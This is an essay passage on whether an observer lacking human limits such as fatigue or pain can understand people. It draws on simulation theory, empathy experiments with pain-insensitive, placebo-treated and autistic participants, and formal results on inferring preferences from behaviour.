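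Co-cognition with the nurse is harder when she is thinking about one of her own limits, for example that she can't face walking down the corridor again. If concept empiricism is true of exhaustion, an observer that has never been tired cannot fully think this thought. It can at best reason about the thought as Jack reasons about Pam's Clear.

### The suspension bridge and the spare mind

Dennett doubted that simulation was a real alternative to theory. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he considered pretending to be a suspension bridge and wondering what he would do when the wind blew. What came to mind would depend on how much he knew about bridge engineering. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different.

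Simulation theorists can answer that imagining another mind differs from imagining a bridge because I have a mind myself. When I imagine having your beliefs, my own reasoning can supply the result without any theory of how reasoning works. This is a good answer to the extent that you and I are alike, but Dennett's objection holds where we differ. For an observer that has never been tired, trying to imagine exhaustion is like pretending to be a bridge.

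Heal pointed out in 1994 that simulation and theory may be hard to tell apart even when a person has the same relevant mechanism as the person they are trying to understand. She imagined unhooking her own heart and using it to find out how fast someone else's would beat after three flights of stairs. On a definition that Davies developed, a person tacitly knows a theory if, for each statement in it, a separate state inside them plays the matching causal role in getting from premises to conclusions. The size of the heart and the resilience of its muscle would each play such a role. Heal would therefore count as tacitly knowing a theory of hearts simply because she had a heart she could use in this way.

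By the same reasoning, anyone who predicts people by consulting their own mind has a tacit theory of minds. Stich and Nichols distinguished simulation from theory by stipulating that a theory must be stored outside the system we use for our own decisions. Heal pointed out that, under this rule, I would be using a theory if I carried a spare mind around for experiments, but not if I used my own mind off-line. She doubted that anything important in the philosophy of mind could depend on that difference.

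A spare mind is also the extreme case of simulation. Suppose the observer builds one that matches the nurse completely, forgetting what she forgets, tiring when she tires and dreading blame as she does. Suppose it is also a subject, with experiences of its own. The observer runs it from the start of the shift, and it skips the check in the eleventh hour. Does the observer now understand the nurse?

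If the observer only looks at the result, it gains only a prediction. The duplicate may know very well what the eleventh hour is like, but the observer is in the same position with the duplicate as it was with the nurse, and now has both tired minds to understand.

However, the observer can do more with the duplicate than with the nurse. It can inspect every state and rerun the shift with a colleague available or a more dangerous drug. It could then find out which considerations influenced the duplicate, and perhaps understand why they seemed good ones. But it would not learn what exhaustion is like, just as a doctor does not learn this by examining an exhausted patient.

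The case would refute the strong form of the shared-limits claim only if the observer itself, without human limits, understood the nurse. If the observer and the duplicate instead understood the nurse together, as a single system, a defender of the strong form could accept that, because part of the system would have human limits.

Alternatively, the observer could take on the limit itself. Stich and Nichols noted in 1997 that we sometimes predict people by actually getting into their situation. If Nichols wants to know how a drug will affect Stich, he can take it himself. An observer that could make itself tired and forgetful for eleven hours would learn what that was like for it. Afterwards it would be like Dishaw's Wise Mentor, no longer under the limit but able to remember it.

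### Roush on working models

Roush (2016), in *Simulation and Understanding Other Minds*, asks what makes the product of either method count as understanding. Roush's answer begins with the things that affect whether something is true. Let p be the statement that the nurse skips the check, let q be the statement that nobody else is free, and let B(p) mean that the observer believes p. The observer's belief should depend on q about as much as the fact does:

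P(B(p) | q) / P(B(p) | not q) ≈ P(p | q) / P(p | not q).

Here P(p | q) is the probability of p given that q is true. If the nurse is four times as likely to skip the check when nobody is free, the observer should be about four times as likely to believe she will skip it. The same should hold for other relevant factors, such as how familiar the drug is.

Meeting this condition is not enough for understanding. Someone who reads a good computer model's forecast of a storm's path meets it, because the computer takes account of the relevant factors, but may have no idea why the storm will take that path. Roush therefore also requires the person to have inner states that vary with one another as the factors and the outcome do. On this view, understanding why something is true means having a working model of what it depends on, "not in one's pocket but somewhere in one's person". Roush adds that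 the computer itself may understand the weather, since it has such a model.

On this account, the observer does not understand the nurse if it only reads the result her duplicate produces. If it connects itself to the duplicate's workings well enough to use them, it gains a working model of its own.

Roush thinks simulation and theory both produce understanding because both give a person a working model, whether that model consists of beliefs, feelings or something more basic. Mirror neurons, for example, fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another do so. Roush argues that this firing alone gives the monkey some understanding of why the other's hand moves as it does. It also lets the monkey recognise that the movement has a goal, which Roush thinks would be hard to capture in a theory.

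Using oneself as the model has drawbacks, however. A nurse who winces at a patient's pain may be slower to help. People who feel others' pain as their own are also easier to exploit by faking pain. An observer that relies only on beliefs about others' pain avoids both problems.

On Roush's account, an observer need not share the nurse's limits to understand why she skipped the check. A tireless observer needs only a good enough model of what her decision depended on. But the observer could have a model that included every one of her reasons and see no more merit in them than in the causes of a storm. Dishaw would say that such an observer did not understand her.

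### Understanding as engagement

In both simulation theory and theory-theory, one person works out another's state of mind, often from a distance. The developmental psychologist Vasudevi Reddy and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher object that we usually get to know people by dealing with them. They call this the second-person view, after the people we address as "you".

In *The second person in the theory of mind debate*, Dullstein illustrates Reddy's view with a student presenting ideas to a supervisor. The supervisor glowers, and the student loses confidence and begins to experience her as hostile. For Reddy, such emotional reactions are part of how we perceive each other, and they let us know people in a way that watching does not. Dullstein objects that another student might take the same frown as a sign of interest, and that nothing could settle which of them was right. This goes too far,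 since they could ask the supervisor, but the objection does show that an emotional reaction is not enough to know what another person thinks.

Dullstein suggests that Reddy's idea is closer to what the philosopher Stanley Cavell called acknowledgement. According to Cavell, when I say "I know you are in pain", I am expressing sympathy rather than certainty. Your suffering makes a claim on me, and if I am certain of it but remain indifferent, I have failed to acknowledge it.

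Gallagher compares our dealings with people to a carpenter's use of a hammer. The carpenter uses it without forming judgements about it, and in conversation we mostly respond to each other without forming judgements about what the other person believes. Dullstein replies that Gallagher has changed the subject, because simulation theory and theory-theory were meant to explain how we make such judgements when we do make them. She thinks a distinction in German helps to clarify his point. *Verstehen*, or understanding, is something one person can do alone, while *Verständigung*, or reaching an understanding with someone, takes at least two.

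In this sense, the observer on the ward does not understand the nurse, because it has never spoken to her. It could ask her why she skipped the check, suggest an explanation and let her correct it, all without being able to get tired. On Reddy's view, the observer would also have to be open to the nurse's reactions. If her irritation at being questioned could not trouble it at all, it would miss part of what Reddy means by knowing her. The limitation that matters here is a social one, vulnerability to what other people think of us, and a being could have it without getting tired or having to die.

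## 2006 to 2025: experiments with people who lack the other person's experience

Researchers can test simulation theory against theory-theory by studying people born unable to feel pain. Simulation theory predicts that these people will judge other people's pain poorly, while theory-theory predicts that they will do about as well as anyone else who has learned what hurts and how people react.

### People born without pain

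Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare inherited condition in which the nerve fibres that carry pain signals do not work. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared people who have it with people who feel pain normally. Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) reports that none of the 12 patients who took part winced or pulled away from long pinpricks, hard pressure or a temperature of 50°C on the skin.

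The patients first read descriptions of painful events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt other people. Their ratings did not differ from the control group's. Their judgments of how much pain people's faces expressed were also much the same as the controls'. Finally, they watched video clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar and a boxer badly straining an ankle, with no visible or audible signs of pain. The patients gave these clips lower pain ratings than the controls did, differed more from one another, and reacted with less aversion.

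The ratings measured a narrow kind of cognitive empathy, the ability to work out how much something hurts somebody. The patients could do this without having felt pain as long as they had other evidence, such as a grimace or having heard that dentists' drills hurt. When they saw only the fall, they had to estimate the pain from the event itself, which most people can do partly because they remember how it felt to fall. The videos therefore support the weak form of the shared-limits claim, but only when the injured person gives no sign of what they feel.

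Danziger and colleagues also found that patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions attributed more pain to others. They did not find this in the controls. They concluded that people who cannot feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to compensate. This may be right, but with 12 patients, a few individuals could have produced the correlation.

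A second study measured brain activity. Earlier research had shown that two areas, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, become active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. Many researchers took this to mean that we understand another person's pain by using our own pain system. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that Danziger's team scanned 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched injuries and pained faces, and that both areas became active in the patients too.

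Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* that the team had expected "a huge difference". The patients had no pain of their own to replay, so activity in these areas does not prove that an observer is replaying pain. The researchers suggested that the areas respond to the emotional significance of an injury. Both areas also respond to grief and to being left out by others, and the patients may have drawn on such emotional pain.

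The two groups differed in other ways. In the controls, but not the patients, more activity in the two areas went with more physical arousal. Empathy scores rose with activity in regions along the midline of the brain that help people take another's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger thinks the patients have to do emotional work that other people can partly skip, and says that for them empathy is "far from automatic". During the scans, bone interfered with the signal from the nearby amygdala, which is important in processing emotion, so Danziger could not rule out that ordinary observers match other people's pain there.

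In people born without a limb, pictures of injuries to that limb activate brain regions linked to emotional empathy, including the anterior insula, according to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*. They are distressed by an injury they could never have, perhaps because they think about what it means for the other person.

The patients refute the strong form of the claim if understanding means working out that someone is in pain, and roughly how much. If it means knowing what pain is like, neither the ratings nor the scans tested it, and concept empiricists would still deny that the patients know. A defender of the strong form could also point out, as Neurocritic does, that the condition affects nerves in the body rather than the brain. Dilthey required only the capacity for a state of mind, and these patients' brains may be able to produce pain if the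 signals reached them.

### Dulling an observer's own pain

The patients had never felt pain and had a lifetime to develop other ways of recognising it in people. Other researchers have studied ordinary observers by dulling their pain for an hour or two and then showing them someone else in pain. These participants all knew pain well from past experience, so the experiments test whether it matters how susceptible they are to it now.

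The best-known experiment is by Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015). *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) summarises it in its introduction. Participants took a placebo pill and felt less pain. Compared with a group that took no pill, they also rated another person's pain lower, found it less unpleasant to witness, and had less activity in the left anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex. Naltrexone, which blocks the body's own opioids, removed both the pain relief and the effect on empathy. An independent group later found the same behavioural result with real painkillers.

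Hypnosis seems to have a similar effect on the brain. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, tested 20 people and excluded three because of poor scans. An anaesthetist used hypnosis to numb each person's right hand, which raised the temperature they called painful by 1.3°C on average. Pictures of hands in painful surgical situations activated much of the brain's pain network when participants were in their normal state, but produced no significant response there under hypnosis. Responses to other unusual pictures did not fall, so participants were not simply paying less attention. They did not rate the pain in the pictures, however, so the experiment cannot show that they understood it less well.

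If an observer really uses their own body as the model, numbing one hand should have its largest effect on how they see injuries to that hand. Hartmann and colleagues tested this in 2021 in a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The procedure went like this:

1. A medical student posing as the study doctor rubbed a gel on the participant's right hand and called it a powerful local anaesthetic. The left hand got what the student said was an inactive gel. Neither gel contained a drug.
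2. The experimenters gave electric shocks to both hands and secretly made those to the right hand weaker, so that the gel appeared to work.
3. In a later task, participants rated shocks to the right hand about 1.6 points less painful than shocks to the left, on a scale from 0 to 8.
4. They then looked at 60 pictures of hands in everyday situations, half of them painful, and rated how much it hurt the other person and how unpleasant it was to look at.

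The researchers recruited 78 people and analysed data from 45. Most of those they excluded had not responded to the placebo. Participants did not rate injured right hands as less painful than injured left hands. The gap in pain ratings between painful and harmless pictures was 5.42 points for right hands and 5.38 for left hands. For unpleasantness, the gap was 3.80 for right hands and 3.67 for left hands, slightly larger for right hands when reduced empathy would have made it smaller. The pain ratings were about eight times as probable if the gel had no hand-specific effect as if it had reduced empathy for the right hand, and the unpleasantness ratings were about 14 times as probable.

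The gel may have had a more general effect. Participants found the pictures less unpleasant than did 38 people who rated them online without a placebo, although the two groups agreed about how much pain the pictures showed. Hartmann and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and it is weak evidence because the participants saw the pictures in a scanner rather than at home, and they also found the harmless pictures less unpleasant.

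Other results are mixed. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* reports that a placebo reduced people's own pain but not the pain they attributed to others, though it made others' pain slightly less unpleasant to them. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) compared 45 people given a placebo painkiller with 45 others. The groups did not differ in empathy, but the placebo group put less physical effort into sparing another person pain.

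Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, call the reductions in earlier placebo studies consistent but concede that their cause is still unclear. "Consistent" seems too generous given the failures. Taken together, the studies suggest that dulling your own pain may make other people's pain bother you less and make you less willing to help. There is much less evidence that it makes you worse at telling how much pain they are in. If so, your current susceptibility to pain matters more for affective empathy than for cognitive empathy.

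Chronic pain does not seem to help people understand other people's pain either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal injury with 15 healthy controls. Both groups were almost always right about whether a picture showed a needle or a harmless cotton bud touching a hand. But those in chronic pain took an average of 942 milliseconds to classify the painful pictures, against 790 for the controls, and rated themselves as less empathetic on a questionnaire. Those who found their own pain most unpleasant reported the least concern for others. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if suffering by itself taught people to understand suffering, but a spinal injury changes much else in a person's life and nervous system, so pain may not be the cause.

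### "I've been there too"

People who want to be understood usually want more than an accurate estimate of their pain. In a 2010 study of the transition to motherhood, Hodges and colleagues filmed 20 new mothers and showed the videos to 60 other women: 20 who had never been mothers, 20 who were pregnant with their first child, and 20 who had just had their first child.

The closer a viewer's experience was to the speaker's, the more concern she expressed. When the speakers saw the viewers' responses, they felt better understood by the women with closer experience. But experience made no difference to empathic accuracy, which is how closely a viewer's judgement of a speaker's thoughts or feelings matches the speaker's own report. The new mothers among the viewers also tended to project their own experiences onto the speakers.

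With only 20 women in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, looked for one in four studies with 803 participants in total. Participants watched videos, mostly two or three minutes long, in which young women talked about something bad that had really happened to them, such as signs that a partner was cheating or the illness of a parent. They then rated how strongly the speaker felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6, and said how familiar they were with the experience. The speakers had rated their own emotions on the same scales. If r₁ to r₁₀ are an observer's ratings and s₁ to s₁₀ are the speaker's, the observer's error is

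|r₁ − s₁| + |r₂ − s₂| + … + |r₁₀ − s₁₀|.

In the first study the average error was about 16, or 1.6 points per emotion.

In all four studies, observers who were more familiar with experiences like the speaker's were less accurate, although the researchers had expected them to be more accurate. Across the studies, an observer who was one standard deviation more familiar with such experiences was about 0.37 standard deviations less accurate (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.49). In the first two studies, this was true only of participants told to imagine how the speaker felt. It was not true of those told to imagine how they themselves would feel, perhaps because everyone in that group was already thinking about themselves. In the last two studies, it was true regardless of the instructions. When the researchers asked participants what they expected, 77% in the third study and 81% in the fourth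 thought that people who had been through something similar would be more accurate.

In the fourth study, Israelashvili and colleagues also asked participants how the videos made them feel. Those with similar experience felt both more concern for the speaker and more distress of their own. Concern was associated with slightly better accuracy, and distress with worse. The overall effect of similar experience on accuracy, −0.32, was the sum of three parts: −0.19 through distress, +0.06 through concern, and another −0.19 that neither explained. The researchers think the story reminds people of their own bad experience, and the distress draws their attention away from the speaker. Someone who could avoid the distress might still benefit from the experience.

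The researchers could not assign people to have had a cheating partner, so something else about those who had might explain the result. The question about familiarity also covered things that had happened to someone the participant knew. Some people may also choose high numbers whatever the question. Observers gave the emotions an average rating of only about 2 out of 6, so such people might look both more familiar with the experience and less accurate.

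*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* describes a smaller study that avoids this last problem. Women aged 18 to 25 watched a video of another woman telling an emotional story from her life, then watched it again and moved a slider to show how they thought she felt as she spoke. Their accuracy was the second-by-second correlation between their ratings and her own. A correlation depends on whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a habit of choosing high numbers does not lower it. The 31 listeners who had been through something similar were less accurate than the 41 who had not, and they remembered about three fewer of the 66 facts in her story. The researchers suggest that listeners' own memories compete with what they are hearing. The study used only one story and was not preregistered, so it adds only modest support.

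These results count against the weak form of the shared-limits claim as a general rule about accuracy, but they do not show that experience is useless for every kind of understanding. A woman whose partner has cheated on her may know what betrayal is like and still be wrong about whether a particular speaker is more angry than sad. Rosaldo had an accurate account of the Ilongot's rage before his bereavement, which gave him a sense of the rage's force. No one in these experiments measured whether observers had that sense of a speaker's emotion, or asked them to explain why a speaker's reaction made sense to her.

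### When memory fades, and when people ask

*Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* cites work by Ruttan and colleagues (2015) on why some people who have endured a hardship are harsh toward those enduring it now. The emotional impact of an event fades with time, so people come to underestimate how bad it was and judge others in the same situation more harshly. This finding concerns how people respond to someone rather than how accurately they read a face or a story, but the response stems from misjudging their own past experience.

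It is also a problem for Dishaw's Wise Mentor, who has to remember how important professional success once seemed. A well-rested nurse may remember that she used to get through the eleventh hour of a shift, forget how little she cared about anything by then, and conclude that her colleague is careless. An observer that had never been tired would not make this mistake, because it would have no faded memory to trust. With good records of what nurses do late in a shift, it might judge her colleague more fairly.

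Information does improve accuracy. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) told people to take another person's perspective before judging that person's emotions. Israelashvili and colleagues report that this made people spend longer on the judgements without making them more accurate. Asking the other person about their perspective did make people more accurate, as Hempel and Abel would have expected.

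This also helps explain why experience seems useful in some experiments and harmful in others. Danziger's accident videos gave viewers no evidence of what the injured people felt, but viewers who had felt pain themselves could draw on that experience. The women in the later videos described their feelings at length, so a viewer who relied on her own past was replacing good evidence with weaker evidence. An observer's experience may be most valuable when the other person cannot or will not say what they feel, as might be the case with a nurse who is afraid of looking incompetent.

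### Sight and autism

While the people in these studies differed in what had happened to them, other researchers have compared people who differ in how they perceive the world. Blindness is especially relevant here because it is a limitation that only some people have.

In *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler (2023) tested 29 visually impaired people, 14 of them totally blind, and 27 sighted people. Each listened to 40 stories of 10 to 15 seconds, in which actors played either sighted or visually impaired narrators. Some stories were neutral and others were about something bad, such as an illness or a loss. After each story, participants said how they felt, as a measure of affective empathy. They then chose which of three statements was true. The statements were about either what the narrator thought or the facts of the story.

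Participants felt worse after the negative stories, and it made no difference whether the narrator's sight was like theirs. Matching didn't significantly improve their answers to the questions overall either, but visually impaired participants did worse than sighted ones on neutral stories told by sighted narrators. Landmann and colleagues point out that the negative stories were mostly about things everyone knows, such as rejection and failure, while the neutral ones were often about a particular job or hobby. The visually impaired participants had as much trouble with questions about facts as with questions about thoughts, so they probably lacked some background knowledge rather than the ability to understand sighted people's minds.

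The sighted participants matter more for the shared-limits claim, because they lacked the visual impairment that half of the narrators were supposed to have. They answered questions about those narrators about as well as the visually impaired participants did, as one would expect if representing a limit correctly is enough. But these questions were easier, with 81% correct answers against 70% for the sighted narrators, which could have hidden a disadvantage. The researchers based the stories on blind people's accounts and asked visually impaired people whether they were plausible, but sighted researchers wrote the final versions. Choosing the right statement about a 15-second story also requires much less than understanding what it is like to be blind.

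The same question is more contested in the case of autism. Researchers long explained misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people by saying that autistic people find it hard to work out what others think. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that each group finds the other hard to understand because they experience the world differently. He called this the "double empathy problem".

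*Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism* (Dinishak, 2023) examines the difficulty non-autistic people have in understanding autistic people. When simulation theorists say that likeness matters, they usually mean shared beliefs, desires and values. Dinishak argues that likeness in perception and movement matters too. One autistic man, Matt, remembers being terrified as a child when his mother drove through a car wash, because the brushes sounded to him like machine-gun fire. Another, Charles Martel Hale Jr., says that he may frown unintentionally while trying to respond appropriately, and so appear not to understand. Some autistic people walk away mid-conversation because they have trouble stopping or switching movements, and onlookers assume that they want to avoid company.

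Someone who simulates Matt will start from how a car wash sounds to them, so his fear will make no sense. Dinishak concludes that non-autistic people may be unable to understand some autistic people as acting for reasons, or may be able to do so only without simulation. Matt's story supports the second possibility. Once he tells us what he heard, we can see why he was terrified, even though our own hearing hasn't changed. As a child he could not communicate well enough to explain it, and his mother had no other way of knowing.

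If Milton is right, autistic people should understand one another better than non-autistic people understand them. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this in 2020 with a task like the children's game of telephone. In each of nine chains, eight people passed a story from one to the next. The autistic chains kept as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, but chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost more of it. The result suggested that autistic people communicate well with one another, and that difficulties arise between the two groups.

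In 2025 Crompton and colleagues published a much larger study, with 311 people, and did not find the earlier difference. Autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains passed on information equally well. The earlier result rested on only three chains of each kind, so the later one deserves more weight. The larger study still counts against the old view that autistic people are poor communicators, but it doesn't support the idea that people pass on information better to those who are like them.

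Neither experiment settles whether Milton is right about empathy. Retelling a story accurately requires attention, memory and clear speech, but a listener can do it without understanding why someone acted as they did or how a car wash sounds to them.

### What the observers had in common

All these experiments compare people who differ in one respect and are alike in almost every other. The patients who could not feel pain could still be injured, and they had presumably been tired, lonely, ashamed and mistaken. If Danziger is right, they recognised others' physical pain partly by relating it to their own emotional pain. Landmann and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, suggesting that people understand one another through shared emotions even when their circumstances differ. A being that had never suffered at all could not make up for a missing experience in this way.

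The observers who had been through a similar misfortune did worse partly because the videos upset them, and an observer that could not be upset would not have that problem. Every volunteer has grown up needing other people, has been wrong about things, and will die, so experiments on human beings cannot show whether an observer with none of our limits would understand us better or worse than we do.

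## 2016 to 2026: why behaviour alone does not show what a person wants

An observer without human limits can be studied mathematically, though not in experiments on human volunteers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation might still be unable to tell what she wants. No real predictor predicts people this completely, including Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices. The result is the best formal support for the view that prediction is not enough for understanding, because an observer that does not know what a person wants cannot know her reasons.

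Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from how they behave. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey these methods and similar ones in economics. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Such methods usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. But forgetfulness, bad planning and false beliefs also cause errors, and these are not random.

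### One pattern of behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward, R, is a score for each action in each situation, showing how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns the reward into a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. The observer knows the policy π and has to find the planner p and the reward function R.

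Take a nurse who usually gives her patients the right drugs at the right times. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit everything she does:

- She is well-meaning. She wants her patients to recover (R), and her planner (p) is good at finding ways to help them.
- She is a malicious bungler. She wants her patients to get worse (−R), but her planner (−p) always picks the action that serves her wants least.
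- She is a creature of habit. She wants nothing, so her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner would produce the same actions whatever she wanted.

The bungler behaves like the well-meaning nurse because the two reversals cancel. By definition, −p does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for every reward, some planner produces the nurse's behaviour.

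All three explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so observing more of her behaviour could not favour one of them. An observer that only wanted forecasts could ignore the difference, but one that wanted to help the nurse get what she wants would need to know whether she wants to heal her patients or harm them.

Researchers already knew of milder versions of this problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when someone plans perfectly, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that some of these differences are harmless, such as doubling every reward, and that an observer can resolve others by watching a perfect planner in enough environments. The observer cannot resolve the differences between the three nurses this way.

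### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Any pair that fits the nurse's behaviour also generates it, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
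2. The creature of habit consists of the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward. It is therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The malicious bungler consists of the well-meaning nurse and two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the creature of habit, because it has to specify which of the nurse's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

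They do not prove this part of the argument, and it may be wrong. The nurse's brain produces her behaviour, so the shortest description of the behaviour might be a description of how her brain works. If that description included something we could recognise as wants, the simplest explanation might be reasonable.

Even so, simplicity would hardly separate the well-meaning nurse from the bungler. Suppose the minus signs add three bits to the program, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. The bungler would then be one-eighth as likely as the well-meaning nurse, and nothing the nurse did could change those odds. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and the choice of language is a poor reason to decide that somebody means well.

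The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, which it cannot get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Davidson's radical interpreter solved a similar problem by assuming that people are mostly right.

### A chess player who sees three moves ahead

An observer's assumptions about how a person plans can completely change what it concludes the person wants. Suppose a chess player who can see three moves ahead makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in four. The observer starts out 95% sure that the player wants to win. The numbers are invented.

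If the observer assumes that the player has unlimited foresight, the move looks deliberate. Say it has a probability of 0.01 if the player wants to win and 0.9 if the player wants to lose. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the player wants to lose rises from 0.05 to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose the observer accounts for the player seeing only three moves ahead. Both moves looked equally good to the player, so the player had a 0.5 probability of choosing the losing one, whether they wanted to win or lose. The probability that the player wants to lose therefore stays at 0.05. If the player had instead allowed a checkmate in two, which they could see coming, the observer would have good reason to suspect they were losing on purpose.

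The observer had to represent the player's limit but did not have to share it. A far-sighted observer would get the answer wrong if it assumed the player wanted what the observer itself would have wanted by making that move, as a careless user of Grandy's principle of humanity might. An observer that also saw only three moves ahead would not suspect the player of losing on purpose, but it would not notice the mistake either.

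Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model a person as running a search that stops after a limited amount of computation. They estimate that limit and the person's goals together from the person's behaviour. In tests on people's routes, remarks and chess moves, their model matched or outperformed one that treats mistakes as random noise, and its estimates of the limit correlated with measures of chess players' skill.

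A player who wanted to lose, but who looked three moves ahead and always chose the move that seemed worst for losing, would play exactly the same games as a player who looked equally far ahead and tried to win. To work out from the games which player wants to win, an observer has to assume that people generally choose what they think will get them what they want.

### Ignorance and temptation

Someone who smokes every day may wish they could quit. A model could predict every cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what this person values. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this example to explain why their model of how people choose includes false beliefs and temptation.

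They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the 30th day, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

In one of the scenarios, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. She does not foresee the temptation and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar tastes but knows the shop would tempt her, so she takes a longer route to the café. Beth's walk could have other explanations, such as that she was heading for a noodle shop on that route and didn't know it was closed. Given the route, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of wants, beliefs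 and susceptibility to temptation.

Evans and colleagues then showed the program three walks by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and, after taking the long way round, at the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version of the program without temptation concluded that the person preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café, which is consistent with an even split given the margin of error of seven points. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks, and they rated those about temptation highest. This is better evidence that people take such limits into account, but it does not show that they are right about what anyone wants, because Alice and Beth are imaginary.

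People's limits can even make their wants easier to discover. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who choose between two options without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are defined by how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. It shows that an observer can identify these preferences more easily when the decisions are more uncertain. A nurse who is certain that a dose is right has no reason to check it, however much she fears an error. If she is unsure, her decision to check or not shows how she weighs the risk to the patient against the time a check takes.

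All these methods require the observer to have a suitable model of the person's planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the learner does nearly as well as possible in the long run, it can find out which action they prefer in each situation, but it cannot in general find out how they rank the others. A more specific model, in which better actions are more likely but never certain, lets the observer estimate the whole reward. But to fit that model perfectly, a learner would have to know exactly how good every action was, and people do not know this.

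### Predicting people in new situations

An observer that knows what someone wants may still be unable to predict what they will do, because their choices also depend on what they believe. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer that knows an agent's goal and knows the agent always chooses what it thinks will serve that goal best. The observer has also seen the results of every option in one environment and knows the agent's beliefs about those results are correct. The agents in the paper are AI systems, but the mathematics applies to anything that acts on a causal model of the world.

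Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It then has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the earlier results exactly. Under the first, B would succeed in 80% of the new patients and A in 20%. Under the second, B would succeed in 40% and A in 80%. The system will choose B if it believes the first model and A if it believes the second, and its past behaviour does not show which it believes.

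Past behaviour does give the observer some information. Let Δ be the success rate the system expects from B minus the rate it expects from A. Without observations, Δ could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observations narrow the range to between −0.4 and 0.8, which does not rule out either treatment. If the system's beliefs about the original environment are only approximately correct, the range in this example widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. Seeing the system in more environments can narrow the range, but if the observer knows only that something will change, and not how, past behaviour rules out nothing.

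An observer that had watched the nurse on one ward for years might therefore be unable to predict what she would do on a ward where a machine dispensed the drugs, because that would depend on what she believed about the machine's errors. A human colleague with only the same records would be no better off. The colleague could guess that the nurse shared their own beliefs about the machine, but might be wrong.

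### Whether the observer must plan as people do

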